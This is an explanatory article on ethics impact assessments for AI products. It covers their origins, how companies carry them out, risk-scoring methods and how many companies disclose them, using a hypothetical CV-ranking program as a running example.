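# Ethics impact assessments for AI products: how often companies run them, who carries them out, and whether they change decisions

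## What is an ethics impact assessment for an AI product?

An ethics impact assessment is a structured review of an AI product's likely effects on people and society. Assessors judge those effects against both legal duties and ethical values such as fairness, dignity and autonomy. They then recommend changes to the product or to how customers use it. The assessment normally begins before the product is released. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, calls it an ethical impact assessment.

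A formal definition appears in *Ethics assessment for research and innovation* (2017), a workshop agreement from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) that ranks below an official standard. Under this definition, assessors identify the ethical impacts of research and innovation, evaluate them and recommend remedies, "typically in consultation with stakeholders". A list of concerns without recommended remedies therefore does not qualify. An impact is ethical if it concerns rights and responsibilities, benefits and harms, justice and fairness, well-being or the social good.

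### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company is about to sell a program that reads CVs and ranks job applicants for employers. Its lawyers can check whether the ranking would break discrimination law and whether it is legal to process the CVs this way. Its engineers can measure how often the program's top ten match the ten that experienced recruiters would pick.

The program could pass both checks and still do harm. It might rank someone who spent five years caring for a parent near the bottom at every employer that buys it. A prejudiced recruiter can keep her out of one job, but a widely sold program with the same flaw could keep her out of most of the jobs she applies for. *Responsible AI in Recruitment*, guidance from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists digital exclusion among the risks of hiring tools, along with the perpetuation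 of existing biases and discriminatory job advertising. An accuracy test is poorly suited to detecting digital exclusion, because people who never manage to apply online have no CVs in the test data.

An ethics assessor would first ask whether software should rank job applicants at all, or whether a short form and a human reader would do as well. The assessor would also ask who loses out when the program gets it wrong, whether that person can find out and object, and whether recruiters will ever look below the tenth name on the list. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), a questionnaire mainly for officials who buy AI systems, covers some of these concerns. It includes questions about non-algorithmic alternatives and about who has the least power to influence the design.

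None of these questions has a set standard for passing. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2021), a UK government body, separated compliance tools from risk tools on this basis. It classed impact assessment as a risk tool, a type that is more open-ended and requires significant judgement about which risks to consider. The unit said outsiders can contribute expertise or another perspective, but "independence is not strictly required".

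That openness lets assessors catch a harm that no rule covers, but it also lets a company that wants to launch persuade itself that its product is acceptable. Mantelero (2024) argues in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* that the vague principles in earlier ethics guidelines, written before AI regulation, left the industry wide room to fit ethical values to its business interests. Although this criticism is about guidelines rather than assessments, an assessment that relies on the same values has the same weakness unless somebody has the authority to act on its findings.

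### Where the practice came from

Ethics impact assessments for AI products descend from environmental impact assessments. The US Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in December 1969, and President Nixon signed it on 1 January 1970, according to the government's page *About NEPA*. The act requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their proposed actions before making decisions, according to EPA's *What is the National Environmental Policy Act?*

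*Privacy impact assessment* (Clarke, 2009) traces the practice back to these environmental statements and to technology assessment, which the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment practised from 1972 to 1995. According to Clarke, where the law required only a statement, a project could win approval despite severe damage, and the people living with the results grew cynical. Impact assessment emerged in response and shifted attention from the document to the process, with advance publication, public consultation and review.

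In 1977 a US federal commission on privacy complained that existing privacy law gave no way to decide whether a given record-keeping system should "exist at all". Privacy impact assessment took shape between 1995 and 2005. According to Clarke, a proper assessment happens before or alongside development and involves senior managers, rather than being a checklist completed by junior staff. It considers the interests of the people affected and judges the project against their needs and aspirations as well as the law.

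Clarke offers two possible explanations for why organisations adopted privacy impact assessments. The public may have forced them to give up some power, or managers may have learned that privacy scandals make projects fail and added privacy to their list of business risks. The motive matters for AI because a company that runs assessments only to protect itself has little reason to care about harm to people who cannot harm it in return.

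Wright (2010), in *A framework for the ethical impact assessment of information technology*, extended impact assessment from privacy to ethics. The framework takes four principles from the bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice) and adds privacy and data protection. It consists of questions instead of rules because, Wright reasons, the right answer depends on context. Wright's opening example is Google Buzz, a social network launched in February 2010. Google linked Gmail users to the people they e-mailed without asking first, and changed Buzz within days of the outcry. Wright suggests that an assessment might have prevented the problem. This is plausible but impossible to check, because Google could have assessed Buzz and launched it anyway.

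Proposals for AI impact assessments then multiplied. *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research* (Stahl and Leach, 2022) reports more than 40 that were designed or suitable for AI.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted on 23 November 2021, gave the practice its most prominent international backing. It makes ethical impact assessment the first of its eleven policy areas. Under it, states should introduce frameworks for such assessments, which should cover human rights (especially those of marginalised and vulnerable people), labour rights, the environment, and ethical and social implications. Where a system may endanger human rights, its makers should test it broadly before putting it on the market. However, states apply the Recommendation voluntarily, and its passage on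 a regulated procedure is aimed particularly at public authorities, so it places no legal duty on the seller of the ranking software.

### How it differs from neighbouring reviews

Several other reviews cover part of the same ground. In the table, the last column shows how each would approach the applicant-ranking program.

| Review | Yardstick | Usual timing | Example question |
|---|---|---|---|
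| Ethics impact assessment | Ethical values, including but going beyond the law | Before release, with later updates | Should software rank these applicants at all? |
| Data protection impact assessment (DPIA) | EU data protection law | Before high-risk processing of personal data | Does the employer need every detail the program takes from a CV? |
| Human rights impact assessment | Internationally recognised human rights | Often after a problem has surfaced | Does the ranking deny anyone equal access to work? |
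| Fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) | Fundamental rights in EU law | Before certain deployers use a high-risk system | Which applicants could this public hospital's use of the program harm? |
| Audit | Set requirements, or the developer's own claims | Usually once the system is in use | Does the program behave as the seller says? |
| Model evaluation | Numerical targets and benchmarks | During development and after changes | How often does the program misread a CV? |
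| Catastrophic-risk framework | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Before and after release of a frontier model | Could the underlying model help someone make a biological weapon? |

Of the assessments companies routinely do, the DPIA is the most similar to an ethics impact assessment and the easiest to mistake for a complete one. In principle it covers other rights as well as privacy, but Mantelero finds that in practice DPIAs give those other rights minimal attention and usually handle them poorly. For example, the ranking program could store its CVs properly and still rank people unfairly.

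Human rights impact assessment developed around industrial projects in one place, such as a mine, where many rights are at stake at once. AI products are often sold worldwide and usually affect fewer rights. Companies have mostly used the method after a crisis, and they can choose which recommendations to follow.

A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which comes from Article 27 of the EU AI Act, leaves less freedom because those who carry it out must use the results to prevent or reduce the risk. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) explains that the duty falls on only some organisations that use high-risk systems: public bodies, private operators of public services, and all users of certain kinds of system. The article would apply to a public hospital that used the program to rank applicants, but not to the company that sells it.

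Mantelero also argues that a rights-based review ranks fundamental rights above economic interests, so a company cannot simply trade one for the other. An ethics assessment has no such ranking built in, and unless the company adopts one, the assessors may end up weighing an applicant's dignity against sales.

Audits differ from impact assessments mainly in who does them and when. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) defines an algorithmic audit as external scrutiny, usually of a system already in use, and notes that it can form part of an impact assessment. The timing can overlap, because the UK government's list of assurance techniques, as summarised in the law firm Burges Salmon's *AI assurance portfolio of techniques published by CDEI*, also includes "impact evaluation", an impact assessment done after the system has gone into use.

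Model evaluation provides evidence for an ethics assessment but cannot replace it. The UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* describes performance testing as measuring a system against quantitative requirements set in advance. A test can show that a hiring program misreads foreign qualifications twice as often as domestic ones, but people have to judge whether that is tolerable and who should put up with it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology accordingly lists impact assessments, data protection impact assessments, bias audits, performance testing and risk assessments as separate mechanisms in hiring, and advises employers to repeat many of them at several stages.

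The catastrophic-risk frameworks of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have a different purpose. A developer uses such a framework to name capabilities that could contribute to harm on a very large scale, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, set thresholds for them, and commit to stronger safeguards when a model crosses one. A model far below every threshold could still power a hiring tool that shuts out disabled applicants, so a published framework is not evidence that the company assesses the ethics of its products. The two kinds of assessment overlap somewhat in law, because the AI Act's definition of "systemic risk" for the most capable general-purpose models includes negative effects on fundamental rights and society as well as on public safety.

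### Unsettled names

Few companies separate these categories clearly. Berrick (2024) consulted more than 60 companies for *AI Governance Behind the Scenes*, a study for the US non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, and calls the terminology "unsettled". Some governments treat "AI risk assessment" and "AI impact assessment" as synonyms, while others distinguish them. Companies disagree about how either relates to a DPIA. Several of the companies Berrick consulted send every kind of risk review through a single intake process, and chief privacy officers increasingly run AI governance as well.

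Many companies include their ethics questions in a broader AI impact assessment, a general term for any structured review of an AI system's effects. This makes ethics assessments hard to count. A survey about "ethics impact assessments" will miss companies that ask the same questions under another name, and will count companies that have only retitled their privacy form. Some companies also use one assessment for several similar products, so the number of assessments is a poor measure of how many products are covered.

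### Roles and decisions

A product like the ranking program usually involves two companies, the developer that builds it and the deployer (here, the employer) that uses it in its own business. An assessment by either one alone has gaps because each lacks information the other has. The developer knows what data went into the program, while the employer knows which jobs it will be used to fill and whether a recruiter will overrule the ranking. Mantelero criticises the AI Act for not setting out clearly what the developer must tell the deployer.

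The assessors may belong to the product team, which designs, builds and ships the program. Its members know the program best and have the most to lose from a delay. The developer may instead use a separate team or committee that does not report to the product's managers. UNESCO encourages organisations to consider having an independent AI ethics officer oversee assessments. A company can also bring in external reviewers, whom it does not employ.

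If the assessors find that the program marks down applicants for career breaks, the company can respond with a mitigation, which is a change to the product, its use or its safeguards that should reduce the harm. For example, it might delete the feature that measures gaps between jobs, or require employers to read a sample of low-ranked CVs. Some unfairness will probably remain, since other details in a CV can reveal a gap. The risk that remains after mitigation is called the residual risk, and someone has to accept or refuse it.

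A refusal is binding only if there is a release gate, a point that the product cannot pass until a named person or body has approved it. Without a gate, the product team can read the assessment and release the product anyway. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues against treating an assessment as a one-off compliance document and recommends updating it after any material change in the model, the provider or the context. For the ranking program, such a change could be a new underlying model or a first customer in another country.

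For the applicant with the five-year gap, it matters whether the company does an assessment, who does it, and whether it changes what the company decides to build and release.

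## How is an assessment carried out?

Companies usually assess an AI product in four steps, according to Berrick's December 2024 study for the Future of Privacy Forum. They begin an assessment, gather information about the AI model and the system around it, weigh risks against benefits, then choose measures to manage the risks and test whether those measures work. The order varies between companies. Berrick based this account on a workshop, interviews and other meetings in which companies spoke anonymously, so it describes what they say they do. Many of them were members of the forum and probably take assessments more seriously than the average company.

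Each step involves several tasks that can go wrong in different ways. For the applicant-ranking program, the work would start with deciding whether to assess it and continue after employers began using it.

### Trigger and screening

The process starts when someone proposes a new product, a new use for an old one or a substantial change, or when a law requires an assessment. Whoever screens the proposal decides whether it needs an assessment and how thorough that should be. Many of the companies Berrick consulted assess a product to decide whether a team may develop it, again around launch, and again after a major change. Companies differ in which products they review.

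UNESCO rules out systems intended for mass surveillance or for social scoring, which means rating people on their general conduct. The team must establish that the system is intended for neither before going further. The team also considers whether someone else could adapt it for those purposes.

*Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) sets out a more detailed screening method. The Alan Turing Institute, a UK research institute, proposed it to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The project team answers about 70 questions about the system and its setting. Some answers indicate a "prohibitive" risk factor, which calls for preventive action because the possible harm is too severe to manage by ordinary means. Others indicate major or moderate risk factors. If the ranking program's team answered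 that applicants include vulnerable groups who could suffer disproportionately, the resulting report would include an instruction to examine fairness and discrimination.

Screening can fail when a company reuses an old assessment. Berrick found little guidance on when two uses are similar enough to share an assessment. The developer of a hiring program might assess it for warehouse jobs and then sell it to care homes without reassessing it, even though care homes may attract more applicants who have taken time off to look after relatives.

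### Describing the system and its uses

The team leading the project usually fills in a questionnaire, with help from engineers, lawyers and suppliers. The answers should describe how the developer trained the model, what it can and cannot do, who will use it and where, and whom its outputs will affect. UNESCO also asks whether users can opt out of an output, challenge it or reverse it.

Most of the companies in Berrick's study consider unintended uses as well as intended ones. For example, the ranking program's developer may expect recruiters to read every CV in the suggested order, but a busy employer could reject everyone below tenth place without reading their CVs.

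The lead team often lacks the knowledge to answer every question. One company told Berrick that it therefore sends certain questions straight to its technical and legal staff. Some companies also compare the AI questionnaire with their privacy questionnaire and remove duplicates, because product teams resent answering the same question twice.

The hardest information to get is often about another company's model. If the ranking program runs on a supplier's language model, for example, the program's developer needs the supplier to explain what went into the training data and how the model performed in bias tests. Many companies told Berrick that they struggled to get such answers.

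Some suppliers cannot answer an assessment's questions because their training datasets are too large to inspect fully and their models are hard to interpret. Others refuse for commercial reasons. Sometimes the person handling the account is a salesperson or lawyer who lacks the technical knowledge. If the customer buys through a vendor rather than from the model's developer, the vendor may never have received the information.

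Several companies said in 2024 that suppliers had become more open in recent years, although the problem persisted. Some suppliers had begun publishing system cards, which describe a model and its known risks. These are useful, but a general description of a language model is unlikely to show how it treats a five-year gap in a CV, so the program's developer would have to test that itself.

Berrick suggests asking fewer questions, finding someone at the supplier who can answer them and, if necessary, looking for another supplier. One company succeeded by pointing to its legal obligations and to the damage that secrecy could do to the supplier's reputation, but Berrick doubts that this works everywhere. Under UNESCO's approach, buyers can put the questions to bidders during the tender and write requirements into the contract. This seems more promising because a supplier has the strongest reason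 to answer before it has made the sale.

Some companies give well-known suppliers less scrutiny. That saves time, but a supplier's fame is poor evidence of how its model will behave in a particular product.

### Identifying the people affected

The team then uses the description to list the people the product could help or harm, and decides which of them to consult. UNESCO has the team work out how it will reach each group, how much time and money it has to do so, and how far the answers can change the project. Team members also consider how their own backgrounds might limit what they notice.

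Users are the easiest group to identify, and teams may consider no one else. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) found that practitioners struggled to define effects on people beyond a system's direct users. The ranking program's direct users are recruiters. Applicants don't use it and have no business relationship with its developer, so the developer could regularly ask its customers for feedback without hearing from the applicants whom the program ranked lower.

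### Listing harms and benefits

Once the team has identified the groups, it works out what could happen to each. Companies in Berrick's study consider whether a use could worsen inequality, how accurate the outputs are, what happens when the system fails, and whether misuse would affect groups differently. They weigh these risks against benefits such as lower costs or easier access to information.

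Teams often do this work in a meeting, where some people wait for a turn to speak and others keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, adapted two structured methods that should reduce these problems. In a Futures Wheel, participants write a trend in the middle of a page, ask what would happen next, and repeat the question for each answer. For example, if most employers bought the ranking program, applicants might start writing CVs to score well with it. Those who could pay for expert help would then rise in the rankings, pushing down those who could not. In Empathy Mapping, participants choose one affected person and write down what that person would see, hear, say, do, think and feel.

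The list will still be incomplete. Companies told Berrick that they found it hard to anticipate every risk, especially for general-purpose models with a huge range of uses. They also tended to focus on risks they already understood. Many used the assessments to look for risks to the business, such as reputational damage or the loss of trade secrets, which can leave less attention for harm to people outside the company.

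Benefits need the same care, because they may go to different people from the harms. The ranking program might save recruiters hundreds of hours while harming the applicant who took five years off.

### Scoring severity and likelihood

A long list of harms is hard to act on, so assessors usually rank them. A common formula multiplies a harm's likelihood by its severity. Likelihood is hard to estimate because a product's users and uses change over time.

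Leslie and colleagues add scores together instead:

**Risk score = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood**

| Component | Scores |
|---|---|
| Gravity | Minor or moderate 1; serious 2; critical 3; catastrophic 4 |
| People affected | Up to 10,000: 0.5; up to 100,000: 1; up to 1 million: 1.5; more than 1 million: 2 |
| Likelihood | Unlikely 1; possible 2; likely 3; very likely 4 |

Gravity refers to the worst realistic outcome. A serious harm temporarily damages someone's dignity, autonomy or well-being, a critical harm causes lasting damage to them, and a catastrophic harm includes death or irreversible injury. A total of 5 or less means low risk, 5.5 to 6 moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 high, and 8 or more very high.

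The following example for the ranking program uses invented harms and numbers. The developer expects the program to process the CVs of 400,000 applicants at full scale. Every harm therefore gets 1.5 for the number of people affected, because Leslie and colleagues count everyone the system affects, even if few of them would suffer that harm.

| Invented harm | Gravity | People | Likelihood | Total | Risk level |
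|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| The program keeps people with career breaks near the bottom at most employers | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 7.5 | High |
| A violent former partner who works as a recruiter finds an applicant's new address and kills her | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 6.5 | High |
| The program garbles names that contain accents | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 6.5 | High |

A possible killing and a garbled name get the same score, and would at any market size, because the number for people affected is always the same for both. With fewer than 10,000 applicants, for example, both would score 5.5 and count as moderate.

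Multiplication would make the problem worse. If the developer added gravity to the number of people affected and multiplied the result by likelihood, the killing would score 5.5 and the garbled name 10. Leslie and colleagues chose addition partly because their scales are roughly logarithmic, with each level several times worse or more likely than the one below. They also wanted severity to count for more than likelihood.

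A reviewer who sees this tie should look at the separate scores behind the total. The killing has a likelihood score of 1, and Leslie and colleagues say that reviewers should check such a rating with experts and affected people whenever the total is moderate or higher. The developer could ask a domestic abuse charity how often abusers find people through their work, and ask a security engineer which recruiters can see addresses.

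The reviewer should then ask whether the company could put the harm right, since it can correct a name and apologise but cannot undo a death. UNESCO rates this "remediability" alongside gravity, scope and likelihood. Leslie and colleagues leave it to a later, fuller assessment, in which severity takes priority over probability. The developer should therefore fix the address problem first, but should fix the names too.

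The gravity score of 1 for garbled names may also be far too low. If the error stops the program from matching applicants to their professional certificates, people from some ethnic groups will lose jobs because of it, which would be discrimination.

Small changes in judgement can also move a harm into another band. If the product manager called the career-break problem serious instead of critical, and possible instead of likely, its score would fall from 7.5 to 5.5 and its level from high to moderate. Neither choice would be obviously dishonest. Even Leslie and colleagues make a mistake when applying their own scale. They describe a serious, likely harm from a system affecting up to 10,000 people as high risk, but their scores for it add up to 5.5, which is moderate.

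The score was intended only as a preliminary guide to how much checking and consultation a project needs. It is too limited a basis for deciding whether to launch.

The Council of Europe later adopted HUDERIA, a non-binding method that public bodies and companies can adapt. Its Committee of Ministers approved the general methodology in February 2025 and more detailed resources for analysing a system's context in February 2026. The overview in *HUDERIA* keeps much of the Turing proposal's structure: context analysis, consultation, impact assessment and a mitigation plan. Its main variables are scale, scope, reversibility and likelihood, but it gives no formula for combining them. Without a formula, assessors have to rely more on their own judgement, but it is also harder for a company to hide a grave harm inside an acceptable total score.

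### Choosing mitigations

The team now looks for ways to reduce the harms, starting with the most important. Companies in Berrick's study use measures such as human review, limits on how customers may use a system, stronger data security and separate performance tests for different groups. They may then test the system again.

In the invented example, the developer could fix the software that garbles names. If this made the error unlikely, its score would fall from 6.5 to 3.5, which is low. Deleting the feature that measures gaps between jobs might reduce the career-break harm only from likely to possible. Its score would then fall from 7.5 to 6.5, which is still high.

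The scoring can also fail to show that a change has reduced a risk. If the developer hid addresses from recruiters until they made a job offer, the killing could become much less likely. But the total would stay at 6.5, because the harm already has the lowest likelihood score available for something that could happen. A manager who looked only at totals might conclude that the change was a waste of money.

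Test results can also make a product look better than it is. Berrick gives the example of a chatbot that produces far fewer stereotypes in tests after its developer adds safeguards. Real users may ask different questions, so the improvement may not last. Some harms also lack an agreed measure, and the right measure of bias depends on who might suffer from it. The ranking program's developer could look at the results first and then report whichever fairness measure looked best. Choosing the measure before the test would be more convincing.

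UNESCO also has teams list the events that would justify stopping the system immediately. A team will probably find it easier to agree on these before launch than when customers rely on the product.

### Deciding on the remaining risk

To decide whether to accept the residual risk, a person or committee needs the list of harms, the test results, the expected benefits and a statement of how much risk the company will tolerate (its "risk appetite"). They may approve, demand more safeguards or refuse. Depending on the company, a committee or senior executives may sign off on the riskiest uses.

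A company may accept more of one kind of risk than another. One company in Berrick's study would tolerate no cybersecurity risk but was more willing to accept the risks of lending to teenagers. That may suit the lender, but the teenagers bear much of the risk without having had a say in the limit, and the same is true of job applicants.

Berrick also writes that when risk managers advise that a use of AI is very risky, the company's leaders may resist for commercial reasons and tell them to concentrate on managing the risk. The assessment then continues, but rejecting the use is no longer a realistic option. Leslie and colleagues try to keep that option open. They say that when a risk scores very high, experts and affected people should consider whether any mitigation could make it tolerable or whether it is unacceptable.

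### Reviewing the product after release

Some problems appear only once people use a product, so companies may repeat the assessment at fixed intervals, using performance data and user feedback. UNESCO treats its questionnaire as a document to be updated over time and asks, after release, how well the system has achieved its stated aim.

A product can become unsuitable without any change to its software. A compliance expert in the study by Bogucka and colleagues gave the example of a national system for estimating different groups' job prospects. It became unusable during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the account of its limitations had not covered that kind of risk. The ranking program could have a similar problem after a wave of redundancies, when many good applicants would have gaps in their CVs.

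Feedback will miss some harms. A recruiter can report that the program is slow, but a rejected applicant may not know that an employer used it. The developer itself would need to look for harm to applicants, perhaps by having experienced recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked CVs.

### Three designs compared

Companies can build their own questionnaire or start from an existing one. UNESCO's tool, Microsoft's template and the international standard ISO/IEC 42005 differ in what they cover and who has to do the work.

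| Design | What it covers | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment (2023) | Whether AI is justified, who is responsible and whom to consult, then safeguards and effects in seven areas, from safety to public awareness | Mainly officials buying a system, with suppliers answering what the officials cannot |
| Microsoft's Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template (2022) | A review before deployment, with more attention to risks than to benefits and separate treatment of legal matters | Teams inside the company |
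| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | How and when to assess effects on individuals and societies, what to document, and how to connect this with other risk management | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems |

UNESCO's tool is the most useful of the three for a buyer who distrusts the seller. For each area, officials check what safeguards exist and then rate the possible good and bad effects. UNESCO encourages government bodies to publish the completed assessment. The ranking program's developer could use the same questions, but it would be assessing its own product.

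Microsoft wrote its template for internal use, after discussions with its own staff, and supplies a guide to completing it. Bogucka and colleagues compared it with their own template and three others. They think the existing templates focus heavily on risks, and that forms tailored to one company make it harder to compare companies. According to Govers and colleagues, Microsoft's teams can also draw on technical tests when completing the template, including reports from the company's AI development platform and results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

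ISO/IEC 42005 is a guide to the whole assessment process. ISO and IEC, the two international bodies that publish it, intend it to cover a system's foreseeable applications as well as its planned ones (ISO/IEC, 2025). The law firm CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025* explains that the standard does not require certification. A company can therefore say it follows the standard without any outside body having checked. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, requires organisations that adopt it to assess the consequences of their AI systems for individuals and societies.

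### Tests of templates and AI assistance

There is little published evidence on whether any assessment form helps a team notice more harms and deal with them better, as a well-designed one should. Bogucka and colleagues carried out one of the more detailed tests, developing a template with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts and revising it after each round of interviews. The template has sections on the system's use, risks, mitigations, benefits and governance. Practitioners respond to 32 short statements, so they do not have to start from scratch.

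The researchers then used the template to produce a report on an AI meeting assistant at a large technology company. Eight practitioners from that company and five compliance experts read this report and a simpler one with mostly the same content. They rated the template-based report more complete and broader in scope, and found both formats easy to use.

This is weak evidence that the template improves assessments. The 13 participants judged a finished report that the researchers had assembled, and did not write one themselves. Some may also have helped design the template. The paper describes the eight practitioners as different people from the co-designers, but their listed ages, qualifications, specialisms and years of experience exactly match those of eight co-designers.

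Stahl and Leach applied the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a checklist developed elsewhere, to the Human Brain Project, a large neuroscience programme. They concluded that such an assessment can help identify and address ethical problems but works best alongside other measures.

The people who volunteer for these studies may not resemble a typical product team. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), where RAI stands for "responsible AI", warns that practitioners who already care about the subject are more likely to take part. For *RiskLens* (2026), a test of a tool that shows people past AI incidents, researchers recruited 21 participants through social media and university networks. Volunteers with time to spare may be more receptive to a list of things that could go wrong than engineers about to launch a product.

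Researchers have also begun testing AI as an aid for writing assessments. For *Privy* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 24 industry practitioners to write privacy impact assessments with either an AI tool or a template. Thirteen independent privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which method had produced them. This avoids relying on the opinions of people who helped design the form, but with only 12 participants in each group, the study could reliably detect only large differences.

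Govers and colleagues ran ten workshops in which 54 participants, working in groups, considered the effects of either a chatbot companion or a system for allocating donated kidneys, with or without help from AI. AI help improved the quality of the assessments for the chatbot but made little difference for the kidney system, where specialised medical knowledge mattered more. Newer models may do better on the kidney system.

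The participants used AI less when thinking of possible effects and more when grouping ideas and developing mitigations. Govers and colleagues recommend that AI offer hints in the early stage only when a group is stuck. A team that receives a complete list of harms at the start may never think hard about the people its product could hurt.

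## How many companies run ethics impact assessments?

About one large company in 20 says publicly that it runs ethical impact assessments of its AI. This figure comes from *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), a study of 2,972 companies in 11 sectors by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO.

The 5% is a disclosure rate, the share of companies whose public documents show a practice. The share that follow the practice may be higher, because a company can run assessments without publishing anything about them. Surveys produce a self-reported rate, the share of respondents who say their company follows a practice. That rate can be too high, because people like to describe their employer as responsible.

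### What companies disclose

The Foundation and UNESCO found that 836 companies, or 28%, disclosed at least one kind of impact assessment for AI. The other company counts in this table are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages.

| Assessment disclosed | Share of all 2,972 companies | Number of companies | Share of the 836 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any AI impact assessment | 28% | 836 | 100% |
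| Data protection | 18% | 535 | 64% |
| Privacy | 14.5% | 431 | 52% |
| Environmental | 11% | 327 | 39% |
| Human or fundamental rights | 7% | 208 | 25% |
| Ethical | 5% | 149 | 18% |

Because of the rounding, the number of companies with an ethical assessment could be from 134 to 163. The counts for the five kinds of assessment add up to almost twice the 836 companies that disclosed any, so those companies disclosed about two kinds each on average. Some companies may be using two names for the same form, especially for data protection and privacy.

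The report's detailed pages give these percentages as shares of all 2,972 companies, and the arithmetic supports this. The five kinds of assessment add up to about 55%, so if the percentages referred only to companies that disclosed an assessment, almost half of those companies would have no kind of assessment at all. However, the report's page of key statistics introduces the figures for environmental and human rights assessments with the words "Of the companies that do", which would make 7% about 59 companies instead of 208. *The human cost of the AI governance gap* (Fowler, 2026), written by the Foundation's director of responsible business, makes the same mistake with the 18% for data protection.

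Only 28.7% of the 836 companies (about 240) reported a policy for human oversight of AI systems. Of the 447 companies that said they used AI in human resources, which includes recruitment tools like the applicant-ranking program, 7.4% (about 33) said they consulted diversity specialists on AI projects.

### How the Foundation counted

The Foundation collected each company's public documents, including annual and sustainability reports, web pages about AI, privacy and cybersecurity policies, and diversity reports. A large language model compared them with a questionnaire based on UNESCO's Recommendation. It was instructed to fill in an answer only where a document clearly and explicitly supported it. Anything that needed interpretation went into a separate notes field, and the answer counted as "insufficient information".

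This rule is strict. Suppose the developer of the ranking program wrote in its annual report that a senior committee considers how each new product might affect society. A human reader might well count that as an ethics assessment, but the model would probably have put it in the notes.

Staff spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, or about 300 companies. The method description includes no error rate, which matters because a few errors could distort a category as small as ethical assessments. If the model had wrongly recorded an assessment for 1% of the companies that disclosed none, it would have added 28 false cases, nearly a fifth of the 149. The instruction to ignore implicit evidence probably makes missed cases more common, but nobody outside the project can confirm this without an error rate.

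The Foundation also invited companies to check and add to their entries. In the report, it thanks 14 companies, fewer than one in 200, for sharing their practices directly. The results for almost all the others are probably based only on public documents.

The overall rate depends as much on which companies were chosen as on how their documents were read. The Foundation gave more places to sectors where it judged that AI posed greater risks to workers and human rights, then favoured companies with a high market value and many employees. It aimed to draw about 60% of the sample from developed markets and let investors nominate companies. The sample fell 28 short of its target of 3,000 because some companies had published too little to analyse. Counting the missing companies as having no assessments would still leave the overall rate at 28%.

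The sample covers big companies from across the economy, most of which are not in the business of making AI. Only a fifth are in information technology or communication services. The rest include utilities, property companies and producers of raw materials, many of which buy AI instead of building it. Only 43.7% of the companies had published an AI strategy. Even if every company with an ethical assessment were among them, only about 11% of the companies with a published strategy would have one.

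The sample is also unlikely to include a start-up that sells the ranking program, since such a company would have no stock-market value and might never publish an annual report. The 5% figure therefore does not describe AI developers in general, and the rate among small developers could be very different.

### Differences by sector and size

Assessments are more common among the largest companies and in information technology, communications and finance, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO. They tend to be less common among smaller companies and in energy, materials and real estate. The report does not give assessment rates for each group.

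Its figures on related practices suggest the gaps could be large. In communication services, 34.4% of companies said they followed a named framework for governing AI, compared with 26.6% in information technology, 24.1% in finance, 9.7% in industrials and 2.9% in energy. Among companies worth at least $50 billion, 60% had an AI strategy, compared with 33% of those worth less than $2 billion.

Some of the difference between larger and smaller companies must come from publishing habits. A company worth $50 billion employs people to write sustainability reports and has investors who read them. A smaller company could carry out the same assessment and have no obvious place to mention it.

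### What the other 72% may be doing

The remaining 72% of companies either run no AI impact assessments or have not described any clearly enough for the model to count. The data cannot support Fowler's claim that they "do not conduct any" assessment because, according to the report itself, a lack of disclosure does not confirm inaction.

Some of the 72% are probably assessing their products in private. More than 800 companies in the sample are based in Europe or the UK, where the law sometimes requires a DPIA but generally lets the company keep it confidential. Some of these companies have almost certainly completed DPIAs for AI systems without mentioning them in an annual report.

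Companies may also be afraid to publish first because nobody knows what "good" looks like. Fowler gave this explanation in an interview for Context's *In Data*, an article from the Foundation's own newsroom.

Pressure from investors can raise disclosure rates, whatever companies do internally. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on their social and environmental performance, brought together investors who contacted 44 technology companies about AI ethics. Within a year and a half, 19 had published AI principles for the first time, according to the Alliance's report *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). Some told the Alliance privately that the investors' interest had prompted or hastened publication. Principles are, however, much easier to publish than assessments.

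Disclosures can also overstate how much assessment companies do. A company that assessed one chatbot three years ago could truthfully write that it conducts ethical impact assessments, and could count the same as a company that assesses every product. A sentence in a sustainability report also doesn't show that the assessors recommended any remedies, which the CEN definition requires. The 5% is therefore a reasonable minimum for the share of companies that do something they call an ethical assessment, but the share that do it properly could be lower.

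### What companies say in surveys

Surveys make AI governance look much more common. Four from 2025 and 2026 show how much the results depend on the question asked. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) ran one with the consultancy McKinsey and published the results in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That survey had nearly 500 respondents, according to *AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG. The other three come from the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals; from ISACA (2026), an association for people who work in IT audit and security; and from the consultancy PwC (2025).

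| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
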